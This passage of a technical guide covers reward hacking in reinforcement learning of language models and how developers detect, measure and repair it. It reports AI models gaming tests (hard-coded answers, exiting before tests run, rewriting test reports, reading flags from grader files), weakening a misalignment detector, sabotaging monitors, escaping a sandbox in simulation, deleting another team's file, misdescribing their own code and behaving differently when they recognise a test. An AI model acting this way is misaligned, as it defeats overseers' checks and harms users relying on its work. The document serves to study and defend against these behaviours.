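| Answer matcher or unit tests, out-of-date responses | A small β, such as 0.005, with k1 in the reward or corrected k3 in the loss | Stability |
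| Correctness plus format or length bonuses | Gate the bonuses, then treat as above | The KL penalty doesn't stop an easy bonus from dominating |
| Learned reward model | A KL penalty with a target divergence; also try gradient regularisation | Scores become unreliable far from the training data |
| Judge model | Gradient regularisation or a KL penalty from the first step | Unregularised training can collapse |
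| Reward with no upper limit | Put limits on the reward first | Rare, huge errors can pay off at almost no divergence |

β is probably too high if the divergence stays near zero, the reward levels off early, and the responses still look like the reference policy's. The clearest confirmation is a second run with β cut to a third or a tenth. If audited accuracy rises along with the reward, the penalty was holding back useful learning.

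β may be too low if the reward keeps rising while audited accuracy stalls or falls, especially if the text becomes repetitive, switches language or fills with odd symbols. Sudden jumps in divergence followed by a drop in reward suggest instability, which a small penalty may fix. A steady rise in divergence is not a warning by itself, because a policy also has to move away from the reference to learn the task. Nor is a low divergence per token reassuring, since adopting a simple hack may barely raise it.

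If the share of accepted responses that are reward hacks stays about the same across a wide range of β, developers need to repair the verifier instead of tuning β further.

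## Catching an exploit during training and responding to it

A policy may find exploits that the starting model never produced, even after developers have carefully audited the reward. To notice these exploits, developers have to record more during training than the verifier's verdicts.

### What the training record cannot reveal

The verifier described earlier runs three test cases on a function meant to return the largest prime factor of a number, so a lookup table of the three answers passes. The table is a hack if the designers want a function that works on every number, but it is correct if they only need those three answers.

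Moya and colleagues prove a limit on monitoring using this kind of ambiguity, which also limits what a KL penalty can guarantee. They consider two hypothetical runs with the same prompts, verifier, starting model and random seed. In one run every accepted response is correct, and in the other many are hacks. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training updates the weights identically at every step, and the runs leave identical records, including every response, probability and gradient.

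An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in hacked runs and in the corresponding clean ones. If it catches 90 percent of the hacked runs, it also goes off in 90 percent of the clean ones. Knowing that some accepted responses are hacks doesn't identify them either, because the record is consistent with any given response being correct or a hack.

The proof assumes that the verifier's verdicts are the only information available about the task. A person who recognises a lookup table in a response is using outside knowledge, and a stricter test suite also adds information. Even a chart of response lengths can help someone who knows roughly how long a legitimate solution should be.

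### The audit correction

Moya and colleagues add the missing information by auditing accepted responses and using the labels to correct each update. The correction moves the weights in the direction that makes the audited hacks less probable. Because hacks and correct answers share the same weights, this alone could also make correct answers rarer. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. If g is the gradient of the acceptance rate and h is the gradient of the audited hack rate, the correction is

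u = −λ( h − (h·g/‖g‖²)g )

where λ sets its strength. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the acceptance rate is the sum of the correct rate and the hack rate. Any reduction in hacks then produces an equal increase in correct answers.

For a made-up model with two weights, let g be (1, 0) and h be (0.3, 0.4), and suppose the audits cover every hack. The table shows how fast each rate changes, in arbitrary units.

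| Correction | Hack rate | Correct rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | +0.70 | +1.00 |
| Push against hacks only, λ = 2 | −0.20 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Projected correction, λ = 2 | −0.02 | +1.02 | +1.00 |

The simple push removes hacks faster but slows the learning of correct answers. With the projected version, the hack rate in this example keeps rising unless λ is above about 1.9.

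On the digit-replacement task, plain GRPO ended with 2.2 percent correct answers. The projected correction reached 97.2 percent when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2 percent when they audited each one with a probability of one quarter. In simulations with a small neural network, the correction also lowered the hack rate, whereas the rate rose under gradient regularisation.

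Partial auditing probably worked so well because the language task had one main hack, copying the hint. Any audited example would point in nearly the same direction as the hacks the audit missed. A verifier with many unrelated errors would probably need more labels. The labels were also exact, which is rare outside a toy task.

### What to record and how to read it

Most developers will not have labels for every update, so they need measurements to help them decide when to investigate. None of the changes in this table proves that a policy is hacking.

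| Measurement | Change that suggests an exploit | Innocent causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward component | An easy component nears its maximum while correctness stalls, or passes suddenly appear on problems the policy never solved | The policy learns the format first, the prompts get easier, or it has learned a new skill |
| Held-out accuracy under a stronger check | It stalls or falls while the training reward rises | Memorised training problems, sampling noise, or a changed token limit or answer parser |
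| Response length | A sharp drop, as in guessing, or steady growth, as in padding for a rubric | Less repetition, harder prompts, or GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers |
| Gradient norm | A sudden rise, sometimes followed by a fall towards zero | Honest learning, a reference reset, or unstable training on out-of-date responses |
| A fixed sample read by people | More accepted responses that don't do the task | New readers, changed standards or an unclear task |

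Developers should chart each reward component separately because the total can rise even when one component falls. In the search-agent run described earlier, the total rose while exact-match accuracy fell. Verma's troubleshooting guide recommends checking the components and auditing the agent's behaviour whenever reward rises while evaluation scores fall.

A gap between reward and held-out accuracy could also come from overfitting. Running the stronger check on the accepted training responses helps to distinguish overfitting from reward hacking, since memorised answers will pass it and hacks will not.

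Small evaluations produce false alarms. At an accuracy of 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4 points with 500. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the comparison was expanded to 500.

The gradient norm measures how large a change a batch calls for. With pass-or-fail rewards, a GRPO group's update tends to be largest when about half the responses pass, and it is zero when all or none do. An exploit that spreads through a group can therefore make the norm rise and then fall, but so can a correct method that spreads the same way. A jump in the norm is mainly useful for choosing which steps' responses to read.

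For the human check, developers can keep the same prompts throughout training, so that changes in the responses come from the policy and not the prompts. Suppose people read 50 accepted responses at each check, each from a different prompt. They have a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one hack if hacks make up 5 percent of accepted responses, but only a 39 percent chance if they make up 1 percent. Mixing in older responses without their dates would show whether the readers have become stricter.

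People who read a model's outputs can notice things that nobody thought to measure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, staff saw the model Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding more and more disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. A chart of response length might have shown the extra text, but not its content.

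People should read the model's final code as well as the reasoning that precedes it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, reports cases where a model reasoned about an honest algorithm and then submitted a hack. This was more common with a KL penalty, but the study compared too few runs to be sure that the penalty caused it.

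### Stopping the run and repairing the environment

When an audit confirms an exploit, developers should stop training on the affected environment and keep the checkpoints and sampled responses. Hacking took over the LeetCode runs within about 100 steps, so a delay of a few dozen steps can matter.

A team can pause part of its training without stopping the whole project. In 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It resumed most of them with new monitoring and left some paused for manual review. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Both pauses were responses to security incidents,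 and a single faulty test suite would usually justify a smaller response.

Developers next need to identify the exploit and find when it began. They can write a detector for the suspicious action and run it over the responses stored at each training step. As with screening, the detector should flag the action even when the answer is correct.

A model may have learned the behaviour in a different environment from the one where developers noticed it. Anthropic traced the notes addressed to "the reviewer" back to environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. Developers therefore need to search the other environments for the same flaw before repairing one and moving on. They can then rescore the stored responses with the repaired verifier, which should reject the known hacks and still accept the correct answers.

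In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its training mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after they had been repaired and had passed a new review. But some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have, because human reviewers had dismissed correct automated flags as false positives. A reviewer who dismisses a flag should probably have to record which accepted responses they read.

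### Choosing a clean checkpoint

After repairing the environment, developers should resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread. In the Mythos Preview case, Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour.

A checkpoint that looks clean on a chart may already be too late to restart from. A hack rate of 2 percent will appear near zero on the chart, but about 28 percent of groups of 16 responses will include at least one hack, compared with 1.4 percent at the LeetCode model's original rate of 0.09 percent. The best checkpoint to restore is the latest one at which the detector finds the hack no more often than in the starting model. Developers also need to restore the optimiser's state and any moving reference policy from the same point, and discard training data that the policy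 generated after it.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint discards useful learning, but continuing from the contaminated one with a repaired verifier can be very slow if the policy has mostly stopped attempting the task. A group with no passes produces no update. Suppose the policy makes a genuine attempt only 1 percent of the time and one in five of those attempts succeeds. Once the verifier rejects every hack, only about 3 percent of groups of 16 will contain a pass, compared with 97 percent for a model that always attempts the task and whose attempts succeed equally often.

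The policy may also have learned more than the one exploit that developers fixed. In the Countdown-Code experiments, several models that had seen a few hacks during fine-tuning did not appear to hack until reinforcement learning rewarded it, and the hacking could then carry over to other tasks. A low hack rate after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the policy has lost its tendency to hack, especially if other environments still have flaws.

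In one run by Golechha and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly, so the collapse had not cured the hacking. They saw similar collapses and recoveries in several long runs and have no explanation for them.

A model can recover from a hack without a rollback. The audit correction worked on a model the researchers had already taught to hack, and the reflected penalty removed an established hack from the LeetCode model when a reliable check covered every pass. But those experiments measured the hack the researchers already knew about. Rolling back is safer when a clean checkpoint exists and losing the training done since then is acceptable.

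### Rerunning with several seeds

One rerun without hacking is not enough to show that a repair worked, because the first few hacks are rare and their timing is largely random. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs with a countermeasure ended with either almost no hacking or hacking in 40 to 60 percent of responses. The researchers concluded that a single run would often have misled them.

If hacking still breaks out in 40 percent of runs after a repair, the chance that three reruns all stay clean is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. For ten reruns, the chance is about 0.6 percent. Ruling out a breakout rate of 25 percent or higher with 95 percent confidence takes eleven clean runs in a row.

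Eleven runs are practical for a small model, since each LeetCode run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. For a large model, developers could start several short branches from the clean checkpoint, each with a different seed, and continue them well past the point where the exploit previously became dominant. The exploit could still emerge after the branches end, so developers have to keep monitoring the main run.

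### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

An exploit can do more harm than wasting compute and producing a model that is bad at its task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers first made sure that a model knew about certain hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents about them, such as invented blog posts. They then trained the model on programming tasks where those hacks worked. One hack exits the program before any test can fail, another returns an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with, and a third changes the test report to "passed". Finally, they gave the model six tests of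 misalignment unrelated to earning reward on code.

According to *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie, Anthropic finds*, an article in The Decoder, a model asked to write a tool for detecting misalignment produced a weakened version. Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but not in programming. This is another reason to roll a model back rather than correct it later, since tests of the corrected model may cover only the situations in which it now behaves well.

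In a later test, Anthropic deliberately trained one of its large Opus-class models on 80 of its own real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor the company's public models behaved as badly in the same security simulations.

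This comparison is good evidence that heavy exposure to hackable environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about an ordinary run, which mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the tests may not match real behaviour exactly. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

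Golechha and colleagues repeated the 2025 design with open models and a public set of competitive programming problems, with mixed results. When the models knew about the hacks only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved on two of the tests, and their average score across tests.

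| Model and seed | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the effect came from the test about framing a colleague. On two other tests with more general questions, misaligned answers stayed between 1.5 and 7.5 percent. The increase over a control run without the loopholes was clear for the larger model but less clear for the smaller one, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

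The experiment also raised doubts about what causes the effect. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, fine-tuning on documents about reward hacking increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an increase the Anthropic team had not seen. When applied to open models, some of the original tests also counted gibberish, confused answers or philosophical discussion as misaligned. Golechha and colleagues therefore used a stricter judge and dropped two tests, so their scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

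They suggest several reasons for the weaker effect. Their environment had only three hacks, which a model could memorise without learning to pursue reward in general. Open models may also associate hacking less strongly with bad behaviour, or have a weaker sense of being a particular assistant with particular values. The last two ideas fit their explanation of emergent misalignment, in which a model goes from doing bad things to being the sort of model that does them. No one has yet tested any of these explanations directly.

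Developers cannot count on a final safety test to catch the problem. In a September 2026 assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests such as a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution.

### Inoculation prompting

If the wider damage comes from what a model learns about itself when it cheats, making the cheating something it was asked to do might prevent that damage. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. If a model games its coding tests, for example, the training prompt might tell it to hard-code the answers.

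When the training prompt encourages hacking, a model that hacks is also following instructions. Training can then reinforce the hack without teaching the model to cheat when nobody has asked it to. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this method ties the bad behaviour to a context the model won't meet in normal use. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) quotes one prompt that tells the model the run is partly a test of whether the environments are vulnerable, so hacking them is helpful.

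The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's experiments, prompts that allowed hacking reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it. A plausible reason is that a model rewarded for hacking after a warning learns to disobey as well as to cheat. Adding a warning to the prompt without closing the loophole may therefore make the misbehaviour worse.

The evidence from smaller models is weaker. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to hack to an instruction not to. It learned to hack with all of them, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. But the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor came with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what the method should achieve. Each prompt was tested in only one run, and this model showed little misalignment in that setting to begin with.

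*Steering RL Training* tested whether inoculation stops the hack itself from carrying over to ordinary prompts. One training prompt told the model that its only aim was to pass the tests, another asked it to look for loopholes, and a third explained the exact loophole. In some runs the model rarely hacked once the researchers removed the prompt, but in others it had learned the hack almost completely. Combining the first and third prompts gave the best protection but also reduced coding performance the most. Developers can also only explain a loophole they already know about.

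These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because a model could keep the hack without becoming generally misaligned. The LeetCode study measured only the hack, while Anthropic's measured wider misbehaviour and didn't test whether the hack carried over to ordinary prompts. For now, inoculation seems most useful as a precaution against exploits developers haven't found. It is a poor substitute for fixing a known exploit, because asking a model to hack also makes it learn the hack faster.

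*Shallow Beliefs* reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents about hacking did not protect against emergent misalignment from reward hacking, so changing what a model has read seems not to be enough.

A newer method separates the hack from the rest of the model with removable weights instead of a removable prompt. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog) describes this method, called GRAFT. When a monitor flags a response as a hack, the trainer uses that response to update only a set of extra weights, which developers delete after training. In the experiments, the remaining model had learned the intended task, and deleting the extra weights could remove even hacks that the monitor had missed. Possibly the extra weights had come to produce both flagged and unflagged hacks, which reduced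 the training pressure on the main weights to learn either. Hu and colleagues have tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

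## Judging whether the trained model has learned the task

A training run can end with a high reward and no known exploit even though the model has learned very little. The score may have risen because of a hack nobody has looked for, because the model now writes its answers in a form the verifier can read, or because training brought out an ability the model already had. Each test in this table rules out an explanation that the tests above it may leave open.

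| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| A stronger verifier on new problems | The training verifier accepted wrong answers, or the model memorised its training problems |
| Tasks rewritten so that shortcuts fail | The hack also fools the stronger verifier |
| Comparison with a model trained without the loophole | The model improved, but the loophole kept it from learning more |
| Comparison with a model trained on uninformative rewards | Almost any training would have raised the score |
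| Success over many attempts, compared with the base model | The model only became more consistent on problems it could already solve |
| Several seeds | The result was luck |

A stronger verifier alone can greatly change the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a security company's study, reports an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 frontier models at 23 cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden string. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the string from the evaluation system's files.

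### Renaming the objects in a task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, rewrote tasks so that one common kind of hack would fail. Their puzzles describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. The hack is to answer "train0 is eastbound". An ordinary verifier accepts both answers, because it checks only that the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right label.

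Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the model's answer again on a copy of the puzzle. The copy renames the trains and cars, so train0 becomes t1, but keeps their colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the answer about train0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a hack. The test needs only the final answer, so outsiders can apply it to models whose weights and reasoning are private.

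Each model answered 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. The last column adds the hacks to the correct answers to give the score an ordinary verifier would have assigned.

| Model | Hacks in 1,000 puzzles | Correct, hardest 250 | Accepted by an ordinary verifier, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
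| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

On the hardest puzzles, an ordinary verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, GPT-5 mini at high effort second, and GPT-5 last, which is the reverse of the true order. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more correct answers and also more hacks.

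Some answers put the list in the form of a rule, for example by defining an eastbound train as one that has any of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to hide the hack. But the models were told to give a rule, so they may have used that form simply to follow the instructions.

The researchers also conclude that only models trained with RLVR use the hack, because the GPT-4 models, GPT-4.5 and the three Ministral models never used it. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so the researchers had to assume which of its models had received RLVR. Two of the three Olmo models had received RLVR and never hacked. The comparison between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B is more informative, because the newer model had the same kind of training for longer and began to hack.

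The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Scores on the originals then kept rising while scores on the renamed copies levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward came from the renamed copies, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run with each verifier, on one kind of puzzle, but the difference is large and fits what the verifiers check.

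Renaming catches only hacks that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by its properties, as in "a train with a short red car and three wheels, or one with a long blue car and a flat roof". That answer would still pass after the renaming, but it would probably fail on new trains that follow the same rule.

It also matters whether the model sees the new names before it answers. Helff and colleagues recheck an answer the model has already given, which tests whether that answer depends on the names. In the LeetCode evaluation, the models saw the grader's new function name and wrote a replacement under that name, so the hack still worked. Sampling a new answer in this way tests whether the model can adapt its hack.

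Developers can also add loopholes on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants them in terminal and coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses them. Developers can then measure the hack rate without human readers or a judge model. A low rate is weak evidence that the model avoids other exploits, because it may ignore the planted loophole and find one that nobody planted.

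### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve at maths even when its rewards contain no information about maths. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards based on the correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 of those points depended on rewarding the right answers. Even rewards that tended to favour wrong answers could improve the model.

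Their explanation starts from GRPO's clip, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Without it, random rewards would push every token up as often as down, and the average update would be zero. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, so upward pushes on it always count in full. Downward pushes on both tokens stop after a 20 percent fall, so on average, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

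Training therefore amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often work through a problem by writing code without running it. Training with random and other uninformative rewards raised how often they did this from 65 percent to over 90 percent, and accuracy presumably rose because the habit helps these models. Amplifying a habit can also do harm, as when Python-like code displaced the arithmetic in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

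The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so a result on Qwen models alone is weak evidence that a new reward works, no matter how many seeds it covers.

Contamination is another possible explanation. If Qwen's pretraining text included the benchmark's problems, almost any further training might make the memorised answers easier to retrieve. This would also explain why other model families gained less. One way to test for contamination is to use problems published after the model's release. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a reward that used no correct answers, and still found considerable gains on problems from 2025, which the 2024 Qwen models are unlikely to have seen. Contamination can't explain those gains, but the paper did not run this test on random rewards.

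Developers can measure such effects directly by training a control copy of the model with random rewards but otherwise the same settings. These include the number of updates per batch, because clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

### Gains from format alone

Xin and colleagues first tested a reward that was 1 if a response presented its maths in a valid format and 0 otherwise. For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as quickly with this reward as with one based on correct answers, and these steps accounted for about 85 percent of the total improvement. The format-only model hardly improved after that, even after 100 steps.

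The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before training | Format only | Correctness | Format's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
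| DeepSeekMath 7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra maths training | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B, maths version | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

The base models must have been able to solve many of these problems already, since the format reward contains no information about the answers. DeepSeekMath is the clearest case, with credited answers rising from almost none to 13 percent. A base model's raw score is therefore a poor baseline. A fairer baseline would be the score of a base model that has seen a few worked examples in the required format, or of one trained briefly on the format reward alone.

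Adding a reward for moderate length raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 56.8 percent, 3.8 points above its average with the correctness reward. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks because one of the three test sets has only 30 problems, and two extra correct answers on it account for 2.2 of those points. The gain over the base model is much larger and remained when the researchers turned the clip off, so the clipping effect can't be the main cause.

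### New ability or better use of an old one

Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly activates knowledge from pretraining. Other researchers think it can also teach models to solve problems that were out of their reach. Both sides rely on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

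pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. This example compares a base model with two models that training could produce from it.

| | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 2% | 31% | 86% |
| Training only sharpens | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 53% |
| Training adds ability | 95% | 20% | 58% | 100% |

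Both trained models beat the base model on a single attempt. With 64 attempts, the sharpened model falls far behind, because it has almost stopped producing the rare solutions to hard problems.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models in several model families solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given many. They concluded that current training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

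GRPO gives this view some support because it can reinforce only the responses it samples. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 will contain a solution. However, the model can get better at that problem by learning methods from related ones, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

One objection is that a large k rewards lucky guesses. Every answer in the American AIME competition is an integer from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 percent chance of including the right one. In 2025, Wen and colleagues therefore counted an answer as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and the trained models kept their lead by that measure.

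Another objection is that most of the runs were too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, with a KL penalty and reference resets. In 2025 it reported that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed on every attempt.

The disagreement is partly about words. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in a formal sense the base model can already produce almost any solution. A more useful comparison sets k to the number of attempts someone could realistically sample and check.

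A real rise in pass@1 is valuable to most users whether or not the ability is new. A fall in pass@64 matters more to developers who plan further training, because the groups of responses sampled on hard problems will contain fewer successes to reinforce.

Comparisons at large k also need a strict verifier. The untrained LeetCode model hacked or attempted to hack in only 0.09 percent of responses, but at that rate a sample of 1,000 responses would contain at least one hack or attempted hack about 59 percent of the time. The original grader could therefore mark problems as solved when the base model had never solved them.

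Developers can estimate pass@k without drawing many separate sets of k answers. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. Putting the observed rate of 20 percent into the simpler formula gives 67 percent, which tends to be too low.

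### When the measurement reverses the verdict

The way a test extracts answers can make a worse model look better. Suppose a base model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly but puts only 20 of those answers in the required box. After training, it answers 45 correctly and boxes them all. If the test counts only boxed answers, the score rises from 20 to 45 percent even though the share of correct answers fell from 50 to 45 percent.

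A token limit can have the same effect. Xin and colleagues list two average scores for a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write long reasoning: 32.1 percent with a limit of about 3,000 tokens and 63.3 percent with about 8,000. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.6 percent, so the fine-tuned model looks slightly worse or much better depending on the limit.

Model rankings can also change between laboratories. Xin and colleagues quote earlier published averages of 63.4 percent for SimpleRL-Zero-7B and 62.0 percent for Oat-Zero-7B. In their own evaluation, Oat-Zero-7B scored 60.0 percent and SimpleRL-Zero-7B scored 53.3 percent.

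Accuracy can rise under one decoding method and fall under another, because training changes the whole distribution of answers. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities. For example, a question might have three possible answers, each one token long. Before training, the model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent and each wrong answer 30 percent. After training, the right answer has 45 percent and one wrong answer has 55 percent. Sampled accuracy has risen from 40 to 45 percent, but greedy decoding has switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

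Developers should therefore choose the extractor, token limit and decoding method before training and use them for every model they compare. If a second extractor or decoding method changes the conclusion, they need to read the responses where the results differ. The final test should also use a different extractor from the one that supplied the reward, which the policy may have learned to exploit.

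### Cheating rates of current models

Independent testers now measure how often released models cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a build cache shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed.

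| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

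The best models rarely cheat on this test, but an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A rate of 4 percent could mean occasional cheating in every scenario or constant cheating in one. The choice of scenarios also affects how models compare. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are level in Gray Swan's results, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10 percent and 30 percent, respectively, on a different, unfinished benchmark.

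In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice describes this as tentative work done in a couple of days. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because the prompt indicated a test, or the line may have acted as a hint that conduct mattered more than score.

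Some of Fable 5.2's remaining cheating was harder to see. In a few environments, it falsely described the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct flags for errors. Anyone who relied on the model's descriptions would have counted those runs as honest.

Anthropic's own audits also suggest that awareness of being tested affects its models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36 percent for Opus 5.5, investigators linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this recognition made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

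### Why fewer visible hacks may not be enough

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asks whether the recent fall in visible misbehaviour means that models are becoming aligned or only getting better at doing what their graders reward. A hack rate can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Working with OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model may skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeking model may never hack if it expects the grader to notice.

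The method starts by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of building lists in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. The measure is

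grader gap = rate(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − rate(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

where each rate is how often that copy writes style A. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting users against the grader matters because otherwise a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

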